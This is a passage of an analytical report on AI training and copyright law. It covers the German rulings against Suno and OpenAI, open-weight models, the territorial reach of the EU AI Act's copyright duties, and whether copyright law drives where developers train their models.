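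Filters can keep memorised works from reaching users, which would be enough if only the output infringes, but they leave the weights unchanged. If the weights themselves infringe, a developer may have to retrain the model, remove it from local servers or buy a licence, even if no customer ever asks for the memorised work. This could be very expensive.

### Local servers and open weights

In July 2026 the Munich court ruled in GEMA's case against Suno, an American music generator whose model was trained in the United States. GEMA had sued over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno ran its website from the US, but its hosting provider stored the model on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses. GEMA argued that Suno was responsible for this storage even if it had not chosen the location.

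In GEMA's case against Suno, LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing the songs at issue in Germany as model parameters. It also barred Suno from copying them in the United States to train a music generator. The court thus treated the US training and the model in Germany separately, so GEMA did not need German law to cover acts in the United States.

GEMA's evidence against Suno was less straightforward than its evidence against OpenAI. Its staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and musical style, but did not describe the melody. They repeated the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times, and Suno makes two recordings per prompt. GEMA then chose the recording that showed the infringement most clearly, though it said others infringed too. Repeating a prompt is a reasonable way to find a memorised melody, but the clearest example from 352 recordings is a poor guide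 to what a typical user would hear.

Keeping its weights out of Germany might not protect a developer, because the court also forbade Suno from communicating the songs to the public in Germany by offering such a model or an application that uses it. If appeal courts accept that a service can communicate memorised songs just by being available, a developer would face German claims wherever it kept its servers.

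Open weights are harder to keep out of a country because anyone can download them. In the Getty case, Smith set out what would follow if she were wrong and Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy. Downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, would count as imports into the UK, and there may have been millions of them. Stability AI would be liable for distributing those versions even though other people had downloaded them. It also knew enough about its training data to meet the Act's knowledge requirement.

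But Stability AI's hosted service, DreamStudio, would not infringe under the import rule. Its users sent prompts to servers outside the UK and received images, so the model never entered the country. A victory for Getty on appeal could therefore make British downloads of an open model unlawful without affecting a closed model trained on the same data. Lewis Silkin says Getty's argument could have made any generative model trained on unlicensed works infringing when someone downloaded it in the UK.

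This would affect British companies that adapt foreign models. A start-up that downloads an open model to fine-tune it would be importing it for business, and if Getty won, the start-up could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect that the model was an infringing copy. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German company that puts an open language model on its own server might be copying any lyrics the model has memorised, even though the company did none of the training.

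A developer can remove a hosted model from a country, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also cannot rely on filters, because users who run the model themselves can leave the filters out. Releasing weights also gives copyright owners better evidence, because they can calculate how strongly the model has memorised their works. With a closed model, the provider can block the prompts they use to test it.

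## Copyright duties for models sold in the EU

European copyright owners have very few grounds to sue a developer that scrapes and trains in Singapore and whose chatbot never reproduces protected text. But if the developer offers its model in the EU, it must comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act's two copyright duties. Lawyers disagree about how much those duties require of a developer that did all its copying outside the EU.

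### The policy and the summary

Both duties are in Article 53, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text. Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. In particular, the provider must identify and comply with opt-outs made under Article 4 of the copyright directive, including by using "state-of-the-art technologies".

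Under Article 53(1)(d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Article 53 exempts most open models from some of the Act's documentation duties, but a company that gives its weights away still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

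According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a summary should describe the public and private datasets a provider used and list the large public ones. For material scraped from the web, it should name the crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of the domains scraped. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

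A large developer that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably find its website on the list, but the publisher of the dolphin article might not. Even a listed publisher would not learn which articles the developer copied, or whether it copied them before or after an opt-out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer copyright owners' questions about particular domains.

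Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such disclosures will not make companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind their datasets stay hidden. This criticism applies well to opt-outs. For example, a list of domains does not show how a crawler interpreted a website's terms of use.

The duties also apply only to model providers. As Quintais points out, Common Crawl and LAION collect or prepare data but are not providers, so the Act does not require them to respect opt-outs. A developer that downloads their datasets may find it hard to check whether they did.

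### Recital 106

Under Recital 106, every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should meet the copyright policy duty, wherever the copying for training took place. Article 53 itself does not specify whether the policy must cover training outside the EU. The recital's stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by "applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union". The law firm Freshfields describes the Act's copyright provisions as apparently aimed at preventing a "race to the bottom".

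Suppose a Paris start-up trains a model in France and leaves out every page with a valid opt-out. Without a rule like Recital 106, a rival could train on those pages in Japan and sell its model to the same French customers.

But a recital is weaker than an article. Recitals explain a law's purpose, and judges use them to interpret its articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union has consistently held that they cannot create rights or duties by themselves. Recital 106 can help a judge choose between two possible meanings of Article 53(1)(c), but it does not bind anyone if the article cannot have the meaning the recital gives it. Lawmakers could have avoided this problem by putting the same sentence in Article 53.

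### Copyright law abroad or a condition of sale

Suppose the Texan company in the travel guide example had done its crawling and training in Singapore. It ignored the German publisher's opt-out, and it now sells its chatbot in Germany. Its position depends on how one reads the Act:

| Reading | Did the company breach the AI Act? | Can the publisher sue over the training under EU copyright rules? |
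| --- | --- | --- |
| EU copyright law covers the training abroad | Yes | Yes |
| The Act sets a condition for selling models in the EU | Yes | No |
| The duty covers only copying in the EU | No | No |

Some scholars defend the first reading. Stieper and Denger, whom Quintais quotes, conclude that the Act gives EU copyright directives direct effect on companies outside the EU. Rosati argues that EU law can apply to copying that was functionally essential to a model people use in the EU, because the copying was part of a broader process connected to the EU.

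The main objection is that copyright is territorial. Under the Rome II Regulation, German copyright does not cover copies that the company made in Singapore. Quintais adds that the AI Act treats training a model and placing it on the market as separate stages. Another of the Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, states that the Act "does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules". Lawmakers are unlikely to have written that if they had meant to extend copyright to training worldwide.

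On the second reading, the company did not infringe German copyright by training in Singapore, but it is not allowed to sell a model in the EU if it ignored opt-outs when training that model. Abbamonte, another scholar whom Quintais discusses, calls this a "market entry requirement". The Commission could enforce the requirement, but the publisher could not claim copyright damages for the training.

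Quintais is sceptical of this reading too. If EU copyright law did not apply to any of the copying, the company complied with all the copyright rules that did apply. Quintais thinks it would be odd to punish it for having no policy of obeying EU copyright law.

The wording supports the second reading more than this objection suggests. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to comply with "a reservation of rights" that an owner has expressed under Article 4. The publisher's robots.txt entry is such a reservation whether the crawler that reads it is in Ireland or Singapore. A judge could therefore find the duty in the article and use the recital only to confirm it. Product rules often work this way. A toy maker may use a paint that is legal where its factory is and still be unable to sell the toys in the EU. But the same provision describes the policy as one for complying with EU copyright law,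 and the company can answer that it did comply.

Peukert, whose work Quintais also discusses, proposes as a compromise that the duty depend on whether the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. This would protect many European publishers from crawlers abroad, but not a Hungarian publisher that rents its web server in Virginia. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright rules already require providers to respect opt-outs when their scraping has a clear connection to EU territory.

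Quintais suggested in an interview that lawmakers could delete the recital or the Commission could clarify it in guidance (Preiss, 2025, *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*). Quintais had just written a report on the subject for the Lisbon Council, a think tank whose research Meta and Google supported. Both companies would benefit from deletion, but the legal problem exists regardless of who funded the research.

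### The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, avoids part of this dispute. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the Code is voluntary, unlike the template for training summaries. A developer that signs it gets a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 53. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the copyright chapter, in which signatories commit to five measures:

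1. They write and follow a copyright policy for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market.
2. Their crawlers do not get around paywalls or other technical protection, and skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
3. Their crawlers follow robots.txt, and they also comply with other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.
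4. They take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing training works unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms.
5. They name a contact for copyright owners and deal with complaints within a reasonable time.

These measures all apply wherever the developer crawls or trains. A signatory that ran its crawler in Singapore to scrape the travel guide for a model it planned to sell in the EU would have to obey the guide's robots.txt file. Quintais called this approach "voluntary extraterritoriality" when the first draft appeared in November 2024 and considered it consistent with copyright law. Preiss reported in June 2025 that the drafters had since removed their references to Recital 106.

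A signatory could follow all five of the Code's measures and still infringe copyright, for instance by overlooking a valid opt-out that was not in robots.txt. It could also install good filters, as the fourth measure requires, and still lose a copyright case in Munich if its model weights on a German server contained song lyrics.

The final text is also weaker than the first draft on datasets made by others. The draft would have required signatories to make reasonable checks before contracting for a dataset, including whether its maker had respected opt-outs. The final commitments on crawling cover only a signatory's own crawlers and those that others run on its behalf. A signatory that downloads Common Crawl's archive can argue that these commitments do not apply, because Common Crawl collects pages for the general public. Copyright law still applies to the download, but a developer outside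 the EU can then rely on the law of the place where it made the copy.

The Code also gives little protection to publishers that depend on Google's search engine. It only encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure opting out of training doesn't directly harm a website's place in search.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

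A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. The disagreement over Recital 106 therefore matters most for these companies. OpenAI has promised to follow robots.txt wherever it crawls, but Meta could argue that Article 53 does not require this for pages it copies in the United States.

### Enforcement since August 2026

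Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026).

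Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the limit is €15 million, because 3% is only €6 million. For one with €300 billion, it is €9 billion.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not postpone any of this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53.

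Enforcement starts later for older models. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025), the AI Office cannot enforce the rules against models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027. Many of those models will be obsolete by then.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright, although Borak had reported beforehand that the office was expected to start with priorities such as safety and security. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a French-language article of 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied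 with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright.

If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. Reports up to early December 2026 describe requests for information but no fines. The Commission has therefore not yet had to defend its interpretation of Recital 106 in court, where a fined company could challenge it.

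The AI Office has less power over individual copyright disputes. Under Recital 108, it should check whether a provider has met its two duties, but it should not make a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The German publisher could use the AI Office's new complaint tool to report a crawler that ignored its robots.txt file. The AI Office might treat that as evidence of a poor policy, but it would not decide whether the developer had infringed copyright in the travel guide.

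*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help in copyright cases, since evidence about a training dataset may emerge only years later, through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

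### What developers have published about opt-outs

Public documents do not yet show whether developers honour opt-outs worldwide. Providers don't have to publish their copyright policies, and the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of theirs. Providers must publish training summaries, but Euractiv reported in August 2026 that many companies had disclosed very little or nothing.

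OpenAI's published instructions for GPTBot and Google's for Google-Extended offer no separate setting for Europe, and the robots.txt format has no field for countries. A Brazilian website can therefore opt out in the same way as a German one. This suggests that each company applies a single rule to pages its own crawlers collect, perhaps because that is easier than working out which websites have European owners. It does not show what either company does with datasets from other sources or with pages it copied before the opt-out.

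Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. Its developers followed a stricter policy. They trained it in Switzerland, outside the EU, and applied robots.txt opt-outs retroactively, removing pages even from crawls made before the owner objected. They also published a training summary for the AI Act. Apertus shows that a developer outside the EU can respect opt-outs even in old data. It is weaker evidence about what commercial companies will do, because a publicly funded project does not have to compete with ChatGPT for customers.

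Better training summaries would let copyright owners check such promises. A publisher that blocked a company's crawler in 2023 and then found its domain in a summary of pages collected in 2026 would have good grounds for a complaint. Researchers could also compare European and American websites with similar opt-outs. If the American ones appeared much more often, the developer was probably honouring only European opt-outs. These checks would miss websites outside the top 10%, and the owner of a listed website might have permitted the copying of some pages.

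### Parliament's demands on models trained abroad

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, calls for much more than Article 53 requires. It passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In paragraph 16, members call for territoriality to be interpreted so that EU copyright law applies to training anywhere in the world if the developer offers the model in the EU. The EU would bar models that do not comply.

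Parliament's proposal combines both readings of Recital 106, because it would extend EU copyright law abroad and make compliance a condition of sale. The Commission can already restrict a model whose provider breaches Article 53, but it must decide case by case whether that is justified. Under the proposal, a model trained lawfully in Japan could be barred from sale in the EU because its training data included pages whose rightsholders had opted out.

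The resolution does not make clear whether this would need new legislation. In paragraph 16, members treat it as a matter of interpreting the existing principle of territoriality. But elsewhere they say the principle "must be adapted" to AI training, as far as EU and international law permit, a change that would be unnecessary if the principle already covered training in Japan.

Parliament also wants developers to itemise every protected work they used, wherever they trained the model. Companies that build products on someone else's model would have to provide similar information, including about articles their chatbots fetch to answer questions. A developer could fairly easily list the web addresses it copied from, since its crawler needs them, but identifying the owner of every text and picture at those addresses would be much harder.

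If a developer did not disclose enough, courts would presume that it had used the copyright owner's work unless it proved otherwise. The developer would also have to pay the owner's reasonable legal costs if the owner won. The presumption would help publishers like Like Company, which could not show that Google had trained Gemini on its articles. But it concerns only whether a developer used a work, so a publisher would still lose a claim over training copies made lawfully in Japan unless EU copyright law covered those copies too. Without paragraph 16, the presumption would therefore achieve little against models trained abroad.

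The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation that Parliament wants. In its written reply, the Commission agreed to explore further ways for copyright owners to get information and to investigate how to strengthen their position when enforcing their rights. It did not commit to the presumption. The reply is organised by the paragraphs it answers, which do not include paragraph 16.

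## Whether copyright law affects where models are trained

Training abroad can save a developer licence fees and damages, but moving costs money, and the developer still faces some legal risk wherever people use the model. A developer that trains in Singapore may still face a lawsuit in Munich over memorised lyrics or a fine under the AI Act. Copyright law therefore gives developers a reason to train abroad only if the law at home is expensive to obey or break and moving is fairly cheap.

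### When moving pays

A developer gains by training abroad if

**F + D > M + X**

- F is the licence fees it saves.
- D is the damages it would expect to pay if it trained at home, meaning the chance of losing or settling a case multiplied by the cost.
- M is the extra cost of training abroad, including delays.
- X is the damages and fines it would still expect to pay after training abroad.

A developer rarely saves both the licence fee (F) and the expected cost of a lawsuit (D) on the same book, because without an exception it would have either paid for a licence or risked being sued.

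Suppose an American developer wants to train on 482,000 books, the number in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. For the price of a licence, the UK government cites a report that Microsoft's deal with the publisher HarperCollins paid authors $2,500 a book. The other assumptions are invented:

- Losing or settling a copyright case costs $1.5 billion. The chance of this is 20% if the developer uses pirated copies and 5% if it buys printed books and scans them.
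- Computing for the training run costs $500 million at home and 20% more abroad. Delays and other moving costs add $50 million.
- Training in a lenient country removes two-thirds of the expected damages, and the rest follows the model to market.
- If the developer would have licensed the books at home, it uses pirated copies abroad.

In millions of dollars, this gives:

| What it would do at home | F | D | M | X | Result of moving |
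| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License every book | 1,205 | 0 | 150 | 100 | Saves 955 |
| Use pirated copies | 0 | 300 | 150 | 100 | Saves 50 |
| Buy and scan printed books | 0 | 75 | 150 | 25 | Loses 100 |

The $50 million gain from training abroad for a developer with pirated books depends heavily on the assumptions. It disappears if the chance of paying damages at home is 15% instead of 20%, if computing abroad costs 30% more instead of 20% more, or if half of the expected damages, instead of a third, still apply when the model is trained abroad.

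The $955 million gain overstates the incentive to move, because a developer would compare moving with its cheapest option at home, which in this example is buying the books. Buying and scanning them at $30 each would cost about $15 million, and expected damages of $75 million would bring the total to about $90 million. Moving and using pirated copies would cost $250 million. American developers therefore have little reason to leave, even with the risk of a settlement as large as Anthropic's, as long as other judges agree with Judge Alsup that training on purchased books is fair use.

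In the UK, a company that buys a book still needs a licence to copy it for commercial training, and no developer could license every page on the open web. A developer there would have to train elsewhere, infringe, or settle for a much smaller dataset. In the EU, a developer can use the open web except for pages whose owners have opted out. The formula therefore predicts a strong incentive to leave the UK, a weaker one to leave the EU and a weak one to leave the United States. If copyright were the main consideration, Japan and Singapore should attract the developers that leave.

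The size of the training run matters too, because M grows with the amount of computing, while F and D depend on the works the developer copies. In the example, a $750 million run with the same books would eliminate the $50 million gain. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites research showing that the cost of training the most expensive models has more than doubled every year since 2016. (Its author is the economist Christian Peukert, not the legal scholar of the same surname who proposed a compromise on Recital 106.) Unless developers' copyright costs have grown as fast, the case for moving has weakened. A company that already rents servers in several countries is an exception, since its M may be close to zero.

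Nobody knows how large F would be for a whole training dataset. The UK government puts the global market for AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of global AI investment in 2024. Peukert counts at least $300 million in deals between AI developers and content providers by September 2025. Both figures are small because developers copied most of their data without paying, so they are a poor guide to what licences for all of it would cost.

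### Where the computing is

The research group Epoch AI tracks large clusters of the processors that developers use to train and run models. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' total performance and China had 15%. A bank's chart, MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), uses Epoch AI's data and adds a rough figure for the EU:

| Place | Share of AI computing | May companies train on the open web without licences? |
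| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About 75% | Unsettled, with good fair use arguments |
| China | About 15% | Not one of the six laws compared |
| EU | Under 5% | Yes, except for pages with a valid opt-out |
| All other countries | About 5% | Generally yes in Japan and Singapore, probably in Israel, no in the UK |

Japan, Singapore, Israel and the UK therefore share about 5% of the world's AI computing with every other country outside the EU, the United States and China. This is strong evidence that developers don't choose locations based on lenient copyright law alone. Japan is the clearest example. Its broad exception has been in force since 2019, yet Epoch AI lists it with Germany and France as a traditional leader in high-performance computing that now plays only a marginal role in AI. Epoch AI attributes the change largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most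 of which are American.

The figures better fit the weaker claim that copyright law might keep training out of a strict country like the UK without determining which of the more permissive countries gets it. The UK government knows of no frontier models trained in British data centres, which is what the formula predicts. But the EU also has little of the world's AI computing capacity, although its law is more permissive.

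Counts of models usually record where the developer is, so they are less useful than figures on computing. Poleg, who charts data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. The chart assigns each model to the countries associated with it, but the servers may be elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but the UK government notes that it has trained frontier models abroad.

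The same database shows that British companies' share of notable models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. Parliament loosened copyright law in 2014 and has not tightened it since, so no change in the law explains this decline. The same law could still have become a bigger obstacle, because models now need far more text and images than they did in 2014. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier to training frontier models, but it also thinks energy costs and access to computing may help explain the decline.

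### Money, chips, power and staff

Money is the simplest rival explanation. *Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions*, a think tank article from CEPA, reports that American companies and investors put more than €101 billion into AI in 2024, about 73% of the global total. The European figure was €18 billion. The article blames Europe's copyright rules for the gap. But the American share of investment is almost the same as the American share of computing, as one would expect if computing follows money. The United States also had the largest technology companies and a deep venture capital market long before chatbots. Copyright could have widened the gap, but we can't tell from these totals by how much.

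Chips are scarce, and governments restrict where the best ones can go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists export controls and infrastructure investment among the factors that determine who can build the most advanced systems. American controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Developers will evidently move training across a border if a law at home or abroad keeps them from getting something essential, as the chip controls did in this case.

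**Power** is a small part of the cost of a model. Peukert cites estimates for several older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, in which energy was 2–6% of the total, hardware 47–65% and staff 29–49%. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add at most about 6% to the cost of such a model. Developers probably care more about whether and how soon a site can get enough power. A generous copyright exception will not attract a training run to a country that can't connect a large data centre to its grid for several years.

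Staff are expensive, but they don't have to live near the servers. Google DeepMind can employ researchers in London and train its models in another country. This makes training easier to relocate than a factory, and a country can lose the training without losing the jobs. The UK government values the work of developing frontier models in Britain at about £2 billion a year.

### What companies say about their choices

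Lawsuits have revealed some training sites. Suno trained its music generator in the United States, and OpenAI told a Canadian court that it crawled and trained outside Canada. Both companies are American, so it is unsurprising that they did not train in Germany or Canada. Stability AI is more likely to have chosen a location for its copyright law, because it is an English company that trained abroad and relied on this in court. But it also needed a large cluster of chips, which Amazon could rent to it, so it may have trained abroad for that reason and used the location as a defence only later.

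Rättzén wrote in 2024 that no developer had yet relocated for copyright reasons. The UK government's 2026 impact assessment does not name one either, but it reports that developers cite British copyright law and litigation as a barrier to training frontier models in the UK. Developers have an interest in saying so to a government that is considering a new exception, though the claim is plausible given how little British law allows. Companies could also avoid Britain because of copyright by never training there, which would not show up as a relocation.

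In a separate report, the UK government expects flexible copyright law, along with other factors, to encourage model development. It is uncertain whether reform would bring significant investment to Britain.

Smaller companies may behave differently. According to survey data in the UK government's assessment, about one in three British AI start-ups is considering a move abroad. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as the main reason, and more than 10% mentioned regulation. Copyright is only one part of regulation, so it is probably the main motive for few of them. Start-ups that talk about moving also usually mean the whole company, but arbitrage requires moving only the training.

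The technology association CCIA, whose European branch defends Article 4, argues in *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) that a British exception for text and data mining (TDM) would affect whether developers train models in the UK, but have much less effect on whether people there use AI. It also expects little effect on licensing. If this is right, British copyright owners earn almost nothing by forbidding training in the UK, because developers copy the same works elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for articles on the open web. It is weaker for private archives, which a developer has to pay for wherever it trains.

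A memo comparing possible training sites, written before any lawsuit or consultation, would be much better evidence than these statements. So would a developer's decision to pay noticeably more for computing in Japan or Singapore than for available capacity at home.

### Copyright and academic research

Economists have more data on whether copyright discourages data mining than on whether it affects where AI models are trained. In the most careful test, which concerns universities, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021) collected 18,441 articles about data mining from 42 large economies, published between 1993 and 2014, for *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*. They calculated the number of data mining articles per 1,000 research articles for each country and year, so that countries that publish a lot in every field would not look unusually good at data mining.

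They then sorted countries by whether academics needed copyright owners' consent to mine works they could already read. After controlling for income per person, population and broadband access, they found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries that required consent, which then included EU countries.

Handke and colleagues also used a measure of the rule of law. If copyright discourages data mining, it should do so most in countries where people usually obey the law. They found that, where the law required consent, strong rule of law was associated with less data mining research. This makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison of countries, since a general shortage of computer scientists would not obviously produce the same pattern.

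The study is still limited evidence about AI companies. It ends in 2014, years before ChatGPT, and a professor has less freedom than Google to do the copying in another country. The data record who published research, but not whether any of the work moved abroad. The EU's 2019 directive could be used to repeat the test. Article 3 removed the need for copyright holders' consent to data mining for scientific research. If the study's finding holds, data mining's share of European research should have risen since then, relative to countries whose law did not change.

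Palmedo (2017), in *The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output*, studied exceptions for research more generally. He compared output by country and subject, and found that scientists in countries with stronger exceptions published more papers and books in later years. The relationship was stronger in lower-income countries, where expensive subscriptions are presumably a bigger obstacle, and in countries where copyright was otherwise stricter. The later output cannot have caused the earlier exceptions. But a government that is investing in science might adopt an exception and increase research grants at the same time, and the grants could explain some of the extra output.

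In *The User Rights Database*, Flynn and Palmedo found that software firms and others in information industries had higher revenues in countries with more open copyright exceptions. They found no associated harm to publishing or entertainment. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body, funded the work.

A later working paper by Palmedo, Imran and colleagues finds that high-income countries tend to have more permissive research exceptions, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons. Rich countries also have better universities and larger software companies, so exceptions and success would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Controlling for average income removes only part of this problem.

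### Copyright and AI companies

Peukert's *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied the same approach to AI. It compared innovation in countries with broad, restricted and narrow copyright exceptions, measured by research papers, open-source projects, patents and new companies. In a summary for the think tank CEPA, Peukert reports that permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones, after controlling for income, population and research spending.

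Peukert puts the UK in the most permissive group, with the United States and Japan, and most EU countries in the middle group. This is a serious problem because EU law is more permissive than British law for a company that wants to train a commercial model. Britain has one of the world's largest AI sectors, so placing it in the permissive group could make permissive law look more successful than it is.

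Peukert is careful about what the comparison can prove. The analysis for the European Parliament finds about 0.5% faster growth in research output, patents and new companies, and warns that other causes are hard to separate from copyright. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, which sound much larger, because it describes growth and they describe levels. Patents and start-ups are also weak evidence of where models are trained, since a British company can patent its work at home and train its model in Virginia.

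Oxford Economics compared seven Asia-Pacific economies in *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026). Its companion article, *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, rates Singapore's copyright rules the clearest and most flexible of the seven and Australia's the least flexible. Singapore also performs well in AI. But Oxford Economics says it also has good research, infrastructure and investment, and seven economies are too few to tell which of these factors, including copyright, matters most.

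Technology companies and their associations have paid for the largest estimates:

| Study | Who paid | Headline estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe Economics (2025) | CCIA | The UK loses $1.1–2.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 without a commercial exception |
| Implement Consulting Group (2026) | CCIA Europe and Google | Restricting commercial mining puts €600 billion a year at risk in the EU |
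| Biga (2026) | Meta | The EU's opt-out rule preserves €942 billion of extra GDP by 2035, compared with requiring permission |

Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) starts with global AI investment of $320 billion and assumes that Britain would normally attract 2% of it, or $6.4 billion. It treats $4.3 billion of this as sensitive to the law on text and data mining (TDM), partly on the basis of a survey. It then assumes that without an exception this part would shrink or stop growing, leaving $1.9–3.2 billion.

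The gap between the two scenarios therefore comes from an assumption about how investors would react, which the study does not measure. The survey gives this assumption some support. Of 500 developers, investors and others in British AI, 66% said projects would have to take place in other countries if those countries protected text and data mining and the UK did not. But people who would benefit from an exception had an incentive to predict bad results without one, and only 25% thought that "many" projects would have to go. The forecast was for 2025, and Britain did not introduce the exception, so it should now be possible to compare the forecast with what investors did.

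**The European estimates** are mostly about something other than relocation. Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, divide their €600 billion into four losses:

- €275 billion from less powerful AI
- €175 billion from slower adoption
- €90 billion from less productive research
- €60 billion from less AI development in the EU

Only the last figure comes close to measuring lost training, and it is a tenth of the total. The figure for slower adoption assumes a one-year delay. Thelle and colleagues also cite Peukert's comparison of countries to defend the current opt-out rule, but in an analysis for Parliament, Peukert recommends against that rule and prefers compulsory licences with a modest fee.

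Biga estimates that an unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to EU GDP by 2035, and that allowing opt-outs would reduce that gain by €258 billion. He also argues that technology capital is highly mobile and that strict rules could drive companies away. These arguments are somewhat inconsistent, because if developers can easily train a model in the United States and sell it in Europe, Europeans keep most of the benefits of using it and the EU loses mainly the training itself. Europe would lose much more only if strict rules also kept foreign models out or made them worse, for instance through conditions on sale. Meta's funding is a reason to check the assumptions closely, but the inconsistency doesn't depend on who paid for the work.

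### Using a non-profit's copies

A company can get some of the benefit of a lenient rule without moving its own training. In the EU and the UK, researchers may copy works that companies could not. If a non-profit does the copying and a company uses the result, M in the formula is close to zero. How much the company saves depends on what the non-profit gives it:

| What the company receives | What it still has to copy | Does the non-profit's exception protect it? |
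| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of links | Every work on the list | No |
| A collection of complete works | The whole collection | No |
| A trained model | The model's weights | Largely, unless the weights contain protected works |

LAION's dataset contains only links and captions, so Stability AI had to download the images itself to train Stable Diffusion. The research exception that protected LAION's own copies did not cover those downloads. LAION saved Stability AI a great deal of work in finding and sorting pictures, but Stability AI still needed a legal basis to copy them.

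The same is true of a collection of complete works, because the company makes a new copy when it downloads the files. In the EU, the non-profit also has a problem, because neither TDM exception allows it to pass copies on. Many developers have used Common Crawl's archive, but their use of it is weak evidence of arbitrage, because an American company could make much the same fair use argument for pages it crawled itself. It may have chosen the archive just because it was free and ready to use.

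If a French university trains a language model under Article 3, copyright owners' opt-outs don't apply, and a company can download the weights and sell a chatbot based on them. The company has not copied any of the opted-out pages unless the weights contain protected text.

Article 3's rule against preferential access would not apply if a company helped pay for a model that the university publishes for everyone. The AI Act may be a bigger obstacle, because a company that puts the model on the EU market needs a policy for respecting the opt-outs that the university was free to ignore. It is unclear whether the company could meet that duty by pointing out that the university had trained the model lawfully.

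Peukert suggests keeping generous exceptions for research, so that universities could go on training models without licences, but charging a levy when a company sells a product based on the results. Other options are a waiting period before commercial use, or a rule that research results be available to all companies on reasonable terms. A levy would reduce the advantage of using a university's model, though someone would have to decide how much of a chatbot's revenue came from that model rather than the company's own work. A company could avoid an EU levy by using a similar model from a university in Japan, unless the levy applied to every model sold in the EU.

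## Whether countries loosen copyright to attract AI developers

Governments may compete over copyright law even if it has only a modest effect on where developers train, because ministers need only believe that developers might leave. Both sides of the debate refer to a race to the bottom, in which each country weakens its copyright law because others have weakened theirs. Copyright owners use the phrase as an accusation. Biga acknowledges the label but argues that governments cannot ignore the pressure.

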